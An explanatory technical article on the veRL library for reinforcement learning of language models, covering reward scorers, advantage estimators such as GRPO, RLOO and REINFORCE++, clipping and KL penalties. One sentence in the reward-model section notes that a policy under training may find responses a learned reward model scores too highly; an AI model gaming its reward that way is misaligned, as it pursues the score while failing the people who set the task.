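# Reinforcement learning algorithms and recipes in veRL: PPO, GRPO, RLOO, ReMax, REINFORCE++, DAPO and PRIME

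## How a training step works and where the reward comes from

veRL, also written verl, is an open-source library for training large language models by reinforcement learning. A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. Reinforcement learning comes later. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, a program or another model scores them, and the library adjusts the model's weights so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. veRL supplies the software for that loop and interchangeable versions of the algorithms that run in it, among them PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) and GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization).

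veRL grew out of the research system described in *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which runs reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on large clusters of GPUs. In the paper's tests, the system's throughput was 1.53 to 20.57 times that of the systems it was compared with. ByteDance's Seed team, which builds the company's AI models, started the project, and in January 2026 the code moved to a community organisation, verl-project. The package page lists Alibaba's Qwen team, NVIDIA, Microsoft Research and Tsinghua University among the groups that use veRL or contribute to it. In RLHF the reward comes from a model of human preferences. veRL also supports verifiable rewards, which come from a program that checks the answer, such as a maths checker or a set of unit tests.

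### One step, in order

The model under training is the policy, or actor. In veRL's synchronous trainer, one step runs as follows.

1. The trainer takes a batch of prompts from the training data.
2. The policy generates responses to each prompt. The setting `rollout.n` fixes how many, and the responses to one prompt form a group. Developers use the word rollout both for this stage and for the responses themselves.
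3. A reward function or a reward model scores every response.
4. The training engine computes the log-probability of every response token under the policy as it stood before the update, the "old" policy. Where the run needs it, a reference policy does the same. The reference policy is a frozen copy of the model, usually the starting checkpoint, and the distance between its token probabilities and the policy's (the KL divergence) measures how far the policy has drifted.
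5. In PPO only, a second model, the critic, predicts at each token the reward still to come.
6. The trainer turns rewards into advantages. An advantage is how much better a response or token did than its baseline, which is the reward that the trainer expected. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.
7. The trainer updates the critic, if there is one, and then the policy.

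Sheng and colleagues divide a training step into generation, preparation and learning. In one of their measurements, generating responses and training the actor took 58.9% of the total time. The learning stage trains the critic before the actor. NeMo RL also uses this order, and NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL* credits veRL for it.

veRL also has asynchronous trainers, which generate the next responses while the current update is still running. They save time at a price, since the responses then come from a slightly older policy than the one that learns from them.

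### Why one setting can change the algorithm

RLHF systems before HybridFlow typically ran a separate program for each model, and each program contained its own instructions for sending and receiving data. To change how the models were connected, a developer had to edit every affected program. Sheng and colleagues say this is why the existing frameworks supported only PPO.

In HybridFlow, a single controlling process determines when each model runs and where its output goes. Within each model, many identical processes share the heavy computation across GPUs without needing central instructions for every operation. The veRL team's post on version 0.7 shows a short controlling loop that calls the rollout manager to generate responses, then the actor's workers to compute log-probabilities, and then the same workers to update the model. The controlling process computes the advantages itself,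 a job that veRL's *Trainer Interface* describes as "light-weight".

Switching `algorithm.adv_estimator` from `gae`, the estimator for PPO, to `grpo` changes which function the controller applies to a table of rewards. The code that spreads the model over GPUs doesn't have to change. Training also no longer uses a critic. According to the *Training Config Reference (Hydra)* for AgentFly, a tool built on veRL, the critic's settings matter only when the estimator is `gae`.

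The single setting is not always enough. GRPO compares responses within a group, so `rollout.n` must be above 1, and comments in veRL's configuration file recommend a separate KL setting for it. ReMax needs an extra round of generation. These are still changes to the order of calls in one program.

In veRL's original design, all the data passed through the single controller, which became a bottleneck for training on images and video. Version 0.8 introduced a new synchronous trainer that sends the data by another route. According to the release notes, this makes multimodal training on 128 GPUs up to twice as fast. The same release deprecated the old entry script, `main_ppo.py`, in favour of `main_ppo_sync.py`. Despite their names, both scripts run the other algorithms as well as PPO, and many published examples still use the old one.

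### Counting the batch

Three settings determine how many policy updates happen in a step. `data.train_batch_size` is the number of prompts, 1,024 by default in veRL's *Config Explanation*. `ppo_mini_batch_size` sets how much of the batch goes into each update, and `ppo_epochs` sets how many times the trainer goes through the whole batch. An older edition of *Config Explanation* gives defaults of 256 and 1 for the last two settings.

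Take 512 prompts with 16 responses each. The policy generates 512 × 16 = 8,192 responses. The mini-batch setting counts prompts, and veRL multiplies it by `rollout.n` before it splits the batch. A value of 32 therefore puts 32 × 16 = 512 responses into each mini-batch and yields 8,192 ÷ 512 = 16 updates. The default of 256 yields two updates of 4,096 responses each. Setting `ppo_epochs` to 2 would double either count. (The `ppo_micro_batch_size_per_gpu` setting only cuts a mini-batch into pieces that fit in memory. It adds no updates.)

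Generating responses takes a lot of compute, and making more updates per batch gets more learning out of them. However, only the first update uses responses from the exact model it changes. By the sixteenth, the policy has already changed fifteen times. The trainer therefore stores the old log-probabilities so that it can compute the importance ratio, a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one, and limit the ratio's effect on each update.

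### From a response to a score

Everything after the third stage depends on the scores. In veRL a scoring function has the name `compute_score` and takes four arguments:

- `data_source`, the name of the dataset that the prompt came from
- `solution_str`, the text of the response
- `ground_truth`, the reference answer from the dataset
- `extra_info`, for anything else the scorer may need, such as the original question.

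A reward manager calls the scorer and passes the rewards to the trainer. The simplest manager, `naive`, processes the batch one response at a time. In veRL's source code of July 2026, it decodes the response's token IDs into text, finds the reference answer in the data and calls `compute_score`. It then fills a table with one cell per token, putting the score in the cell for the last non-padding token and zeros in the rest. A correct response of 300 tokens gets 299 zeros followed by a 1. The advantage estimator determines how much credit the earlier tokens get. If a scorer returns several named values, the manager uses `score` as the reward and records the others.

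By default, veRL chooses the scoring function by the dataset's name. In an example from veRL's documentation, which nano-verl reproduces, `openai/gsm8k` and `lighteval/MATH` each have their own function, and any other name raises an error. Users with their own data supply the path to a Python file and the name of the scoring function in it.

The managers differ mainly in where and how fast scoring happens. Ding's *Reward Loop* lists four: `naive`; `dapo`, which adds a penalty for overlong responses; `limit`, which caps simultaneous calls when the scorer depends on an outside service; and `remote`, which runs the scorer in a separate process. Since these managers spread scoring over many workers, a rule-based scorer can grade each response as soon as the policy finishes it.

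### The GSM8K scorer

GSM8K is a dataset of grade-school maths word problems whose reference solutions end with four hash marks and a number. veRL's scorer searches for that ending. Oumi, a training library that adapted the scorer's code, keeps the strict version of the search, which matches four hash marks, a space, an optional minus sign, and then digits, commas or full stops. If the pattern is missing, the scorer extracts no answer.

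Suppose the correct answer is 72.

| End of the response | Score in veRL's documentation | Score with Oumi's defaults |
|---|---|---|
| #### 72 | 1 | 1 |
| #### 68 | 0.1 | 0 |
| The answer is 72. | 0 | 0 |

The middle row differs because of an optional format score, given to a wrong answer in the right form. veRL's *Implement Reward Function for Dataset* gives this score as 0.1, while the function in Oumi defaults to 0. The choice matters early in training, when the model gets few answers right. A score of 0.1 lets the model learn the format before it can solve the problems, whereas with 0 it gets no reward until both the format and the answer are right.

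The last row is a false negative because the arithmetic is right but the score is zero. A response ending in "#### 72." would also miss the full score, because the pattern captures the full stop and the scorer compares the answers as text. A looser method, available in a similar XTuner scorer, extracts the last number anywhere in the response. It would accept "The answer is 72 apples", though a full stop directly after the number can still prevent a match. It would also accept a response whose last number happened to be 72, even if that wasn't its answer.

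The limit on response length can cause the same error. The default is 512 tokens, and a model that is still reasoning at that point never writes its hash marks.

### Tests, reward models and judges

Programs can earn partial credit. A scorer that ByteDance published in 2025 runs each program against test cases in a sandbox, an isolated environment. It returns 1.0 if the sandbox accepts the program and otherwise the fraction of tests passed, so a program that passes seven of ten tests earns 0.7. The scorer takes the same four arguments as the GSM8K scorer and works without changes to the trainer.

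Ding describes two kinds of reward model for the many tasks that have no answer a program can check. A discriminative model takes the question and the response and outputs a number directly. A generative model writes out an assessment, and the user must supply a function that builds the model's prompt and extracts a score from its text. Users can also combine either kind with rules.

A learned model can score an essay or a piece of advice, but it makes errors, and a policy under training may find responses that the model scores too highly. A generative judge also brings back the parsing problem. Ding's sample code tries to read the judge's last paragraph as a whole number and gives the response 0 if that fails, so a good response can score 0 because of how the judge formatted its verdict.

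### When the checker breaks

Text matching is not enough for harder math problems, because the same answer can be written in different ways, such as 1/2 and 0.5. veRL can call Math-Verify, a separate Python package that parses two expressions and tests whether they are equal. Parsing unusual text can take a long time, so Math-Verify limits parsing time with `signal.alarm()`, a timer that Python programs can set up only in the main thread of a process.

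veRL's reward workers call scorers from other threads. There the timer raised an error, the code around it discarded the error, and the function returned its starting value of 0.0. Every answer scored zero, right or wrong, and no message appeared. yyDing1 (2025) cited a user's report of these zeros in a pull request (a proposed code change) of December 2025, and offered the `remote` manager as a way round them, since a separate process has its own main thread.

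Version 0.8 included two later fixes to the scorer itself. Pull request 5635 stopped the error by switching off Math-Verify's time limits. Without those limits, difficult outputs could hang a reward worker indefinitely, as MaxwellJryao reported in *[reward] fix* (pull request 5839). This second fix runs Math-Verify in a pool of four separate processes, where its own timer works, and adds an outer limit of 30 seconds.

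The new code in veRL improves on the old code by printing errors, but it still returns 0 after an error or a timeout. The 30-second limit also starts when the worker submits the job, so on a busy machine a correct answer could time out while waiting for one of the four processes. Like the old code, the `naive` manager's own optional time limit relies on a kind of timer that, according to a comment in the code, has no effect outside the main thread.

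Checkers can also have security flaws. OSV's advisory *PYSEC-2026-3402* (2026) reports that another of veRL's maths graders, in versions up to 0.7.1, used Python's `eval()` unsafely, which could let an attacker run arbitrary code. Graders process text that a model wrote, so they should treat it as untrusted input.

The effect of a false negative on training depends on the other scores in the group. Suppose four responses to one prompt should score 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the baseline is the group's average, 0.5. Each correct response then has an advantage of +0.5. If the checker wrongly gives the second one 0, the average falls to 0.25. The second response now has an advantage of −0.25, and the update makes correct reasoning less likely. The first response's advantage rises to +0.75, so the update pushes the policy more strongly towards whatever distinguishes it from the second, which may be only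 how it writes fractions.

If the checker fails on every response, as Math-Verify did, all the advantages in a group method are zero and the policy gets no learning signal from the rewards. Under PPO, the critic learns to predict zero. This failure is easy to notice because the reward curve stays at zero. If the checker instead rejects one correct answer in ten, the curve still rises and looks normal, and the surest way to catch the problem is to read graded responses. The `naive` manager can print a few from each dataset, along with their reference answers and scores.

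## How veRL computes advantages: PPO, GRPO, RLOO, ReMax and REINFORCE++

The advantage estimator turns each response's row of token rewards into a second row of the same length, with one advantage per token.

veRL keeps its estimators in a registry, a Python dictionary that maps names to functions. The trainer looks up the value of `algorithm.adv_estimator` there, and an unknown name raises an error. In July 2026 veRL's source code listed 14 names, a few of them faster versions of the same formula. Users can add an estimator without editing the library by putting `@register_adv_est("my_name")` above a function of their own.

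Most of veRL's 14 advantage estimators descend from REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. REINFORCE samples a response and changes its probability in proportion to its reward. The updates are correct on average but vary a lot between samples. Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces this variance, and if the baseline doesn't depend on the response it applies to, the estimate stays unbiased, meaning the average update is unchanged. The estimators differ mainly in where they get the baseline and how they rescale the result.

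### PPO and its critic

PPO gets its baseline from the critic. Its estimator, `gae`, stands for generalized advantage estimation, and works backwards from the last token with two formulas:

δₜ = rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

Aₜ = δₜ + γλAₜ₊₁

Here r is the token's reward, V is the critic's prediction and A is the advantage. Gamma (γ) discounts rewards that come later. δ measures how far one more token changed the outlook compared with the critic's last prediction, and lambda (λ) sets how much the later δ values count. (veRL's PPO page misspells the gamma setting as `algorithm.gemma`. The code reads `gamma`.)

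Take a response of three tokens with a final reward of 1, and set gamma to 1.

| Token | Reward | Critic's value | δ | Advantage with λ = 1 | Advantage with λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With lambda at 1, each advantage is the final reward minus the critic's value for that token, so errors in the critic's later predictions don't affect the advantages of earlier tokens. With lambda at 0, the first two advantages depend entirely on the critic, so they vary less from sample to sample, but any systematic error in the critic biases the update.

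The function then whitens the advantages, shifting and scaling them to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, using the mean and variance over all the response tokens in the batch. If the three tokens above were the whole batch, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 would become 1.06, −0.13 and −0.93. The update would then make the last two tokens less likely, even though the answer was correct and both had done better than the critic predicted. A real batch has far more tokens and a mean nearer zero, but the sign of a token's advantage still depends partly on the other responses.

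The critic's target at each token is the advantage before whitening plus the old value. In the example with lambda at 1, this target is 1 at every token. The loss is half the squared error. The function computes the error with both the new prediction and that prediction clipped to a range around the old value, then keeps the larger error. Moving the prediction beyond that range therefore can't reduce the loss further.

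Suppose the old value is 0.2, the target is 1 and the range is 0.5 either way. A new prediction of 0.8 has a squared error of 0.04, but it is clipped to 0.7, which has a squared error of 0.09. The loss uses the larger error, 0.09, which stays the same as the prediction rises, so this token gives the critic no gradient. If the prediction falls to −0.4 instead, the unclipped error is larger, so the gradient still moves the prediction towards 1. According to veRL's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*, the critic has its own mini-batch size and number of passes over the batch, which defaults to the actor's.

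### The argument for dropping the critic

A critic takes up memory and training time, and PPO for RLHF can need four models loaded at once: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the critic. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) argues that RLHF for language models doesn't need a critic. Researchers developed actor-critic methods for policies that start from random weights, where noisy updates can be destructive. A pretrained model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, so its updates vary less. The reward also arrives only at the end of the response, so it is natural to treat the whole response as one action.

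Ahmadian and colleagues tested the first claim by training a Llama-7B model with PPO at lambda values of 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. Reward rose with lambda and was highest at 1, the setting that relies least on the critic's intermediate predictions. Across their models and datasets, a basic policy gradient method beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate. However, the tasks were dialogue and summarisation, and long mathematical reasoning relies more heavily on a single final reward.

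### Two groups, four responses each

The estimators without a critic are easiest to compare on one example batch. It has two prompts with four responses each, and all eight responses have the same length, several hundred tokens. The responses to the first prompt (group A) have rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the responses to the second (group B) have rewards 1, 1, 1 and 1.

Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). According to veRL's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, they argued that the average reward of a group of responses can replace a critic, which takes a lot of compute to train. veRL adds up each response's token rewards, subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation (plus 0.000001, to avoid dividing by zero). It assigns the result to every token in the response as the advantage.

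Group A has a mean reward of 0.25 and a sample standard deviation of 0.5, so the correct response gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.5 = 1.5 and the others get −0.5. Every response in group B gets an advantage of zero because they all received the same reward.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. If one response in a group of eight is correct, it gets an advantage of 2.47, whereas if four of the eight are correct, each gets 0.94. Without the division, these advantages would be 0.875 and 0.5. Setting `algorithm.norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo` to false turns the division off, as the Dr. GRPO variant requires.

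RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group from each response's reward. Kool and colleagues devised the estimator in 2019, and Ahmadian and colleagues applied it to RLHF. In group A, the correct response gets an advantage of 1 − 0 = 1, and each wrong one gets 0 − ⅓ ≈ −0.33. The estimate is unbiased because a response's own reward never enters its baseline. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) also notes this property, as well as the memory saved by having no critic.

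veRL computes RLOO by a shortcut. It subtracts the full group mean, as GRPO does, and multiplies the difference by n ÷ (n − 1), where n is the group size. RLOO and GRPO without the division therefore differ only by a constant, which is 4/3 for groups of four. If every group has the same size, leaving one response out matters much less than whether to divide by the standard deviation.

### ReMax

ReMax, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2023, needs only one sampled response per prompt, plus a greedy one in which the model picks the most probable token at every step. The greedy response's reward is the baseline. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), ReMax relies on three properties of RLHF: generating a response is fast, the text so far fully determines the model's next state, and the reward covers the whole response.

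With rewards of 0 and 1, the baseline is also 0 or 1. If the greedy answer to prompt A is correct, the correct sample gets an advantage of 0 and the wrong ones get −1, so the policy learns only from the wrong samples. If the greedy answer is wrong, the correct sample gets 1 and the others get 0. In group B, all four responses get 0 or all four get 1. The greedy response doesn't depend on the sampled ones, so the baseline doesn't bias the gradient, but it estimates the expected reward more crudely than an average over several samples.

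veRL's version 0.8 put the greedy and sampled responses into a single rollout request (pull request 6308), so the trainer no longer waits for two rounds of generation. Researchers also use veRL's ReMax as a point of comparison: *SPPO* (2026), on long reasoning tasks, includes the commands for ReMax baselines at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

### REINFORCE++

*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) normalizes advantages over the whole batch instead of over each prompt's group of responses. The basic version can work with one response per prompt, so a batch of a given size can hold more prompts. veRL's `reinforce_plus_plus` adds up the rewards from each token to the end of the response, discounting by gamma, and whitens the totals over the batch.

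Five of the eight example responses are correct, so the batch has a mean reward of 0.625 and a standard deviation of about 0.48. A correct response gets an advantage of 0.77 and a wrong one gets −1.29, whichever group it belongs to. The all-correct group B therefore gets a positive advantage, whereas GRPO and RLOO give it zero. If the model always failed a prompt, every response to that prompt would get −1.29.

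Over many samples, the extra pushes for group B cancel out because the model can't make every answer to a prompt more likely. In any one batch they cancel only partly, which leaves noise in the update.

Whitening by token also lets response length affect the advantages. If the three wrong responses were twice as long as the others, they would contribute twice as many zeros to the mean. The correct responses would then get advantages of 1.10 and the wrong ones −0.91, even though the rewards would be the same.

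The second version, `reinforce_plus_plus_baseline`, subtracts the group mean first and then whitens over the batch. Group A's centred rewards are 0.75 and −0.25, group B's are zero, and the standard deviation over both is about 0.31. The resulting advantages are 2.45 and −0.82 for group A and 0 for group B.

| Estimator | A, correct | A, wrong | B | What it needs besides one response per prompt |
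|---|---|---|---|---|
| `gae` | depends on the critic | depends on the critic | depends on the critic | A critic to train |
| `grpo` | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | More responses per prompt |
| `rloo` | 1 | −0.33 | 0 | More responses per prompt |
| `remax`, greedy answer correct | 0 | −1 | 0 | One greedy response per prompt |
| `remax`, greedy answer wrong | 1 | 0 | 1 | One greedy response per prompt |
| `reinforce_plus_plus` | 0.77 | −1.29 | 0.77 | Nothing |
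| `reinforce_plus_plus_baseline` | 2.45 | −0.82 | 0 | More responses per prompt |

Hu and colleagues recommend rewards of −1 and 1 for the basic version, and say that the baseline version works equally well with 0 and 1. In veRL, the choice often doesn't affect even the basic version, because whitening removes any shift or change of scale. The choice matters if gamma is below 1 or the reward includes a KL penalty.

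### Should each prompt have its own scale?

Hu and colleagues make three objections to GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. The standard deviation is computed from the same few rewards as the numerator, which biases the advantage estimate. When the rewards in a group are nearly equal, the standard deviation approaches zero and the advantage "explodes". The policy also learns to outscore its other answers to the same prompt instead of scoring well overall, which they argue leads to overfitting.

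The bias is real, and RLOO avoids it by not dividing by the standard deviation. The second objection is exaggerated, because no GRPO advantage can exceed (n − 1) ÷ √n, however close the rewards are. That limit is 1.5 for groups of four and 3.75 for groups of sixteen. But trivial differences in reward can count as much as large ones. If a reward model scores four essays 0.501, 0.500, 0.500 and 0.500, GRPO gives them almost the same advantages as group A, as if one were right and three were wrong. A checker that returns only 0 or 1 never produces such near-ties.

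The overfitting objection would also apply to RLOO and the baseline version of REINFORCE++, since they too compare a response with others to the same prompt. The batch's standard deviation also changes, shrinking as the model solves more prompts and more groups centre to zero. With seven groups like B and one like A, the correct response in A gets 4.9 under the baseline version, up from 2.45.

Hu and colleagues ran their experiments in another library, OpenRLHF, and batch normalization usually performed better. They first trained a Llama-3-8B model on 20,000 general prompts with a learned reward model, and tested it on Chat-Arena-Hard, a benchmark of chat answers. REINFORCE++ scored 46.7 with one response per prompt. With four responses per prompt, GRPO scored 46.8 and RLOO scored 44.6. ReMax scored 45.1. The comparison with GRPO favours REINFORCE++, which did about as well with a quarter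 as many responses per prompt.

On logic puzzles, REINFORCE++ averaged 62.1 and GRPO averaged 55.7. GRPO was competitive on the easy puzzles but far behind on the hardest. When a Qwen2.5-Math base model was trained directly with reinforcement learning, the differences were only one or two points, and GRPO scored higher on MATH-500, the test closest to the training data.

The most striking result comes from a deliberately small training set of 30 competition problems. GRPO scored 95% on those problems and 0% on the following year's, while REINFORCE++ scored 71% and 2.5%. GRPO clearly memorised more, but 2.5% of a 30-question exam is less than one question, so neither model had learned much that helped it solve new problems in a single attempt.

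On problems where a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could call Python, the baseline version averaged 24.1%, GRPO 22.6% and PPO 21.9%. The baseline version also used a different KL term from GRPO's, so the normalization may not explain the whole gap.

Hu and colleagues cite three later studies in support of normalizing advantages across the batch. LitePPO found that the batch's standard deviation worked better than the group's. DLER found batch normalization more stable when a length limit cuts off many responses. ScaleRL found that it slightly improved both efficiency and final performance in 16,000-GPU-hour experiments. Such small gains at that scale favor batch normalization but give little reason to expect GRPO to fail.

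Methods that use a critic can still be competitive. In 2025, the project news on veRL's package page reported that VAPO, a version of PPO that keeps a critic, had outperformed the critic-free DAPO on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. PPO did poorly in the Python experiment, but the two results come from different training programs, so they don't settle how much the critic itself contributes.

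### With one response per prompt

veRL's `rollout.n` defaults to 1, and no error appears if a user selects `grpo` without raising it. The code sets the mean to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, which makes the advantage equal to the raw reward. `rloo` also returns the raw reward. With scores of 0 and 1, correct answers still become more likely and wrong answers have no effect, so training can make progress, but it has lost its baseline.

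`rloo_vectorized` gives the same numbers as `rloo` for larger groups, but with one response per prompt it returns zero, so the policy learns nothing from the rewards. In the same case, `reinforce_plus_plus_baseline` still whitens over the batch, so it reduces to basic REINFORCE++.

### Later estimators

Several newer estimators change one part of the calculation:

- `opo` weights the group's average reward by response length. If group A's correct response had 100 tokens and the wrong ones 300 each, the baseline would be 100 ÷ 1,000 = 0.1 instead of 0.25.
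- `gpg` subtracts the group mean and multiplies by the number of responses in the batch divided by the number with a non-zero reward. In the two-group example the factor is 8 ÷ 5, so group A gets 1.2 and −0.4. A matching `gpg` policy loss uses the log-probability directly, without an importance ratio or clipping.
- `grpo_passk` is for pass@k, which counts a prompt as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. Only the best response gets an advantage, equal to its lead over the second best, which veRL by default divides by the group's standard deviation. Two equally good best responses both get zero, and a group of one raises an error.
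- `gdpo` handles several rewards, such as one for format and one for accuracy. It normalizes each within the group before adding them up, so that a reward with a large spread doesn't drown out the others, and then whitens the total. The user lists the rewards by the names that `compute_score` returns.

The optimal token baseline gives each token position its own baseline. This is still an average over the group, but each response's weight depends on how uncertain the model has been up to that position. veRL's *Optimal Token Baseline (OTB)* (2026) defines the uncertainty that one token adds as 1 − 2π + Σπ², where π is the probability of the chosen token and Σπ² is the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary. A token with probability 1 adds 0, and one chosen from two equally likely options adds 0.5. The model already computes these probabilities, so the method needs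 no extra backward pass.

After all the other responses in a group have ended, the longest one has nothing left to be compared with. By default, the code sets the baseline to zero for the rest of that response, because a baseline computed only from the response's own reward would cancel that reward.

The function requires the old log-probabilities and the sums of squared probabilities, which the trainer didn't reliably supply before version 0.8. Pull request 5615 passed in the missing log-probabilities, and pull request 6153 connected the sums. Users must still set `calculate_sum_pi_squared` to true and turn off fused kernels, which combine GPU operations and save memory by never exposing the full table of token scores.

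## Policy losses, averaging and KL control

An advantage determines whether an update raises or lowers a token's probability, and the policy loss limits the size of the change. The training engine computes a loss for each response token, averages these losses, and updates the weights to reduce the average.

veRL keeps its policy losses in a registry, as it does its estimators, and `actor_rollout_ref.actor.policy_loss.loss_mode` selects one by name. veRL's source code of July 2026 lists eleven. The default, `vanilla`, is PPO's clipped loss, and GRPO, RLOO and the others use it too unless the user picks another.

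### Clipping

For a token with importance ratio r and advantage A, the loss is the larger of two numbers:

−A × r and −A × clip(r, 1 − low, 1 + high)

The clip function moves r to the nearer limit if r lies outside the range. `clip_ratio_low` and `clip_ratio_high` set the two limits separately, and DAPO raises only the upper one. If either is unset, the code uses `clip_ratio`, whose default of 0.2 gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2.

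| Advantage | Ratio | Loss | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | −1.1 | The update makes it more likely |
| 1 | 1.5 | −1.2 | None, because its probability has already risen past the limit |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | The update makes it more likely |
| −0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | None, because its probability has already fallen past the limit |
| −0.5 | 5 | 1.5 | None, because of the extra bound |

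In the rows with no effect, the loss doesn't change with the token's probability, so the gradient is zero. Clipping therefore stops an update from going further in the direction it has already taken, but lets it reverse a move in the wrong direction.

The last row requires a third rule. A token with a negative advantage can become five times as likely if updates on other responses raise its probability. The unclipped and clipped losses are then 2.5 and 0.6. The loss takes the larger value, whose gradient is five times as strong as at a ratio of 1, so a few such tokens could dominate an update. For negative advantages, veRL therefore caps the loss at −A × `clip_ratio_c`, which is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 with the default of 3. The disadvantage is that the batch no longer corrects the tokens that have moved furthest in the wrong direction.

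Every ratio is 1 in the first update on a batch, so clipping has no effect there, and a run that makes only one update per batch never clips. The logged value `actor/pg_clipfrac` is the share of tokens beyond the ordinary limits, and `actor/pg_clipfrac_lower` is the share that reached the extra bound.

### Averaging over tokens and responses

`loss_agg_mode` determines how the token losses become one number. Suppose a mini-batch has two responses, one of 100 tokens and one of 900.

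| Mode | Weight of the short response | Weight of the long response | What the code divides by |
|---|---|---|---|
| `token-mean` | 10% | 90% | All tokens in the mini-batch |
| `seq-mean-token-sum` | 10% | 90% | The number of responses |
| `seq-mean-token-sum-norm` | 10% | 90% | The number of responses, then a constant |
| `seq-mean-token-mean` | 50% | 50% | Each response's length, then the number of responses |

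The GRPO paper averages the loss within each response first (`seq-mean-token-mean`). According to veRL's GRPO page, this can be unstable with long chains of reasoning. All of veRL's GRPO example scripts use `token-mean` instead, so they don't train with the paper's loss.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which introduced Dr. GRPO, identifies two biases in the original formula. The first comes from averaging within each response. If both responses above are wrong and have an advantage of −0.5, each token of the short one has a weight of −0.5 ÷ 100 = −0.005 and each token of the long one about −0.0006. Long wrong answers get a weaker penalty per token, so the policy shifts towards them. Among correct answers, the same averaging favours short ones.

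The second bias comes from dividing by the group's standard deviation, which gives extra weight to prompts that the policy almost always or almost never solves.

Dr. GRPO needs three settings in veRL:

- `algorithm.norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo` to false
- `loss_agg_mode` to `seq-mean-token-sum-norm`
- `use_kl_loss` to false.

The first two settings remove the biases, and the third drops the KL penalty. The constant in the second setting is `loss_scale_factor`. If the user doesn't set it, the code divides by the width of the padded response table. That width may vary, so according to a comment in the code, `loss_scale_factor` should be kept constant for the whole run.

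`token-mean` also removes the first bias within a mini-batch, since every token there has the same weight. However, each token still counts for less in mini-batches with longer responses, because `token-mean` divides by a larger number.

### Two places for the KL penalty

A KL penalty discourages the policy from moving far from the reference policy. veRL can apply it in the reward or in the loss, and both options are off by default.

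With `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward`, the trainer subtracts a multiple of each token's KL estimate from that token's reward before it computes advantages. The multiplier, `kl_coef`, starts at 0.001 and can be fixed or adaptive. The adaptive controller takes a target for the KL divergence and changes the coefficient β like this:

error = clip(KL ÷ target − 1, −0.2, 0.2)

new β = β × (1 + error × n ÷ horizon)

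Here n is the number of steps since the last adjustment, and the horizon sets how slowly β responds. If n ÷ horizon is 0.1 and the KL divergence is 50% above its target, the controller clips the error to 0.2 and raises β by 2%. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* traces this controller to the first paper that applied RLHF to language models. With the controller, runs with different random seeds end up at about the same KL divergence, which makes them easier to compare.

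When `use_kl_loss` is enabled, the trainer multiplies the KL estimate by `kl_loss_coef` (0.001 by default) and adds the result to the policy loss. The original GRPO method does this, and veRL recommends it for GRPO.

GRPO's normalization is a good reason to keep the KL penalty out of its reward. Suppose four responses are all correct, and the penalty reduces two rewards to 0.999 and the other two to 0.998. GRPO divides these small differences by a similarly small standard deviation, which gives the responses advantages of about 0.86 and −0.86. The prompt should have almost no effect, but it now trains the policy on KL divergence alone at nearly full strength. Reducing the penalty coefficient barely helps.

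### Right value, wrong gradient

An exact KL divergence needs the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary. veRL usually estimates it from the sampled token alone. If π is the policy's probability for that token and ρ is the reference policy's, the three main estimators are:

- k1 = log(π ÷ ρ)
- k2 = ½ × (log(π ÷ ρ))²
- k3 = ρ ÷ π − 1 + log(π ÷ ρ).

Over many samples from the policy, k1 and k3 average to the true KL divergence, while k2 is slightly biased. k3 is never negative and usually varies less than k1, which is why people often choose it for GRPO.

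The table below gives each estimator's gradient factor. When the estimator is used as a loss, its gradient equals this factor times the gradient of the token's log-probability, so a positive factor makes the token less likely.

| | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value when π = 0.6, ρ = 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Gradient factor | 1 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| Value when π = 0.01, ρ = 0.1 | −2.30 | 2.65 | 6.70 |
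| Gradient factor | 1 | −2.30 | −9 |

Only k2 gives the correct factor, log(π ÷ ρ). The average KL divergence depends on the policy in two ways: through the estimate at each token, and through how often the policy samples that token. When the trainer differentiates the loss, it treats the samples as fixed and so misses the second effect. With k1, the first effect averages to zero, so the loss adds noise without restraining the policy. k3's correction is too weak for tokens that the policy has made more likely and too strong for those it has made less likely.

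In the reward, by contrast, k1 is the right choice, because the policy gradient multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by its reward, which includes the estimator's value. k2 and k3 are never negative, so in the reward they penalise even tokens that the policy already samples too rarely. Liu analyses both placements by their gradients and argues that GRPO's KL term may come from advice about estimating a value, which is not what the term does in a loss.

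veRL's names ending in a plus sign, such as `k3+`, combine the two properties. They report the value of the named estimator but use k2's gradient. For months this feature only crashed. The code passed the name, plus sign included, to a function that recognised only the plain names, and training stopped at the first step that used KL. MaxwellJryao (2026) fixed it in pull request 6058, merged on 20 April 2026 and included in veRL's *v0.8.0*. The suffix matters only in the loss, since the trainer doesn't differentiate the reward.

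veRL also caps the plain k3 at 10, and its gradient is zero beyond that cap. Once the policy makes a token about 14 times less likely than the reference policy does, the KL loss no longer raises that token's probability. `k3+` avoids this because veRL doesn't cap k2.

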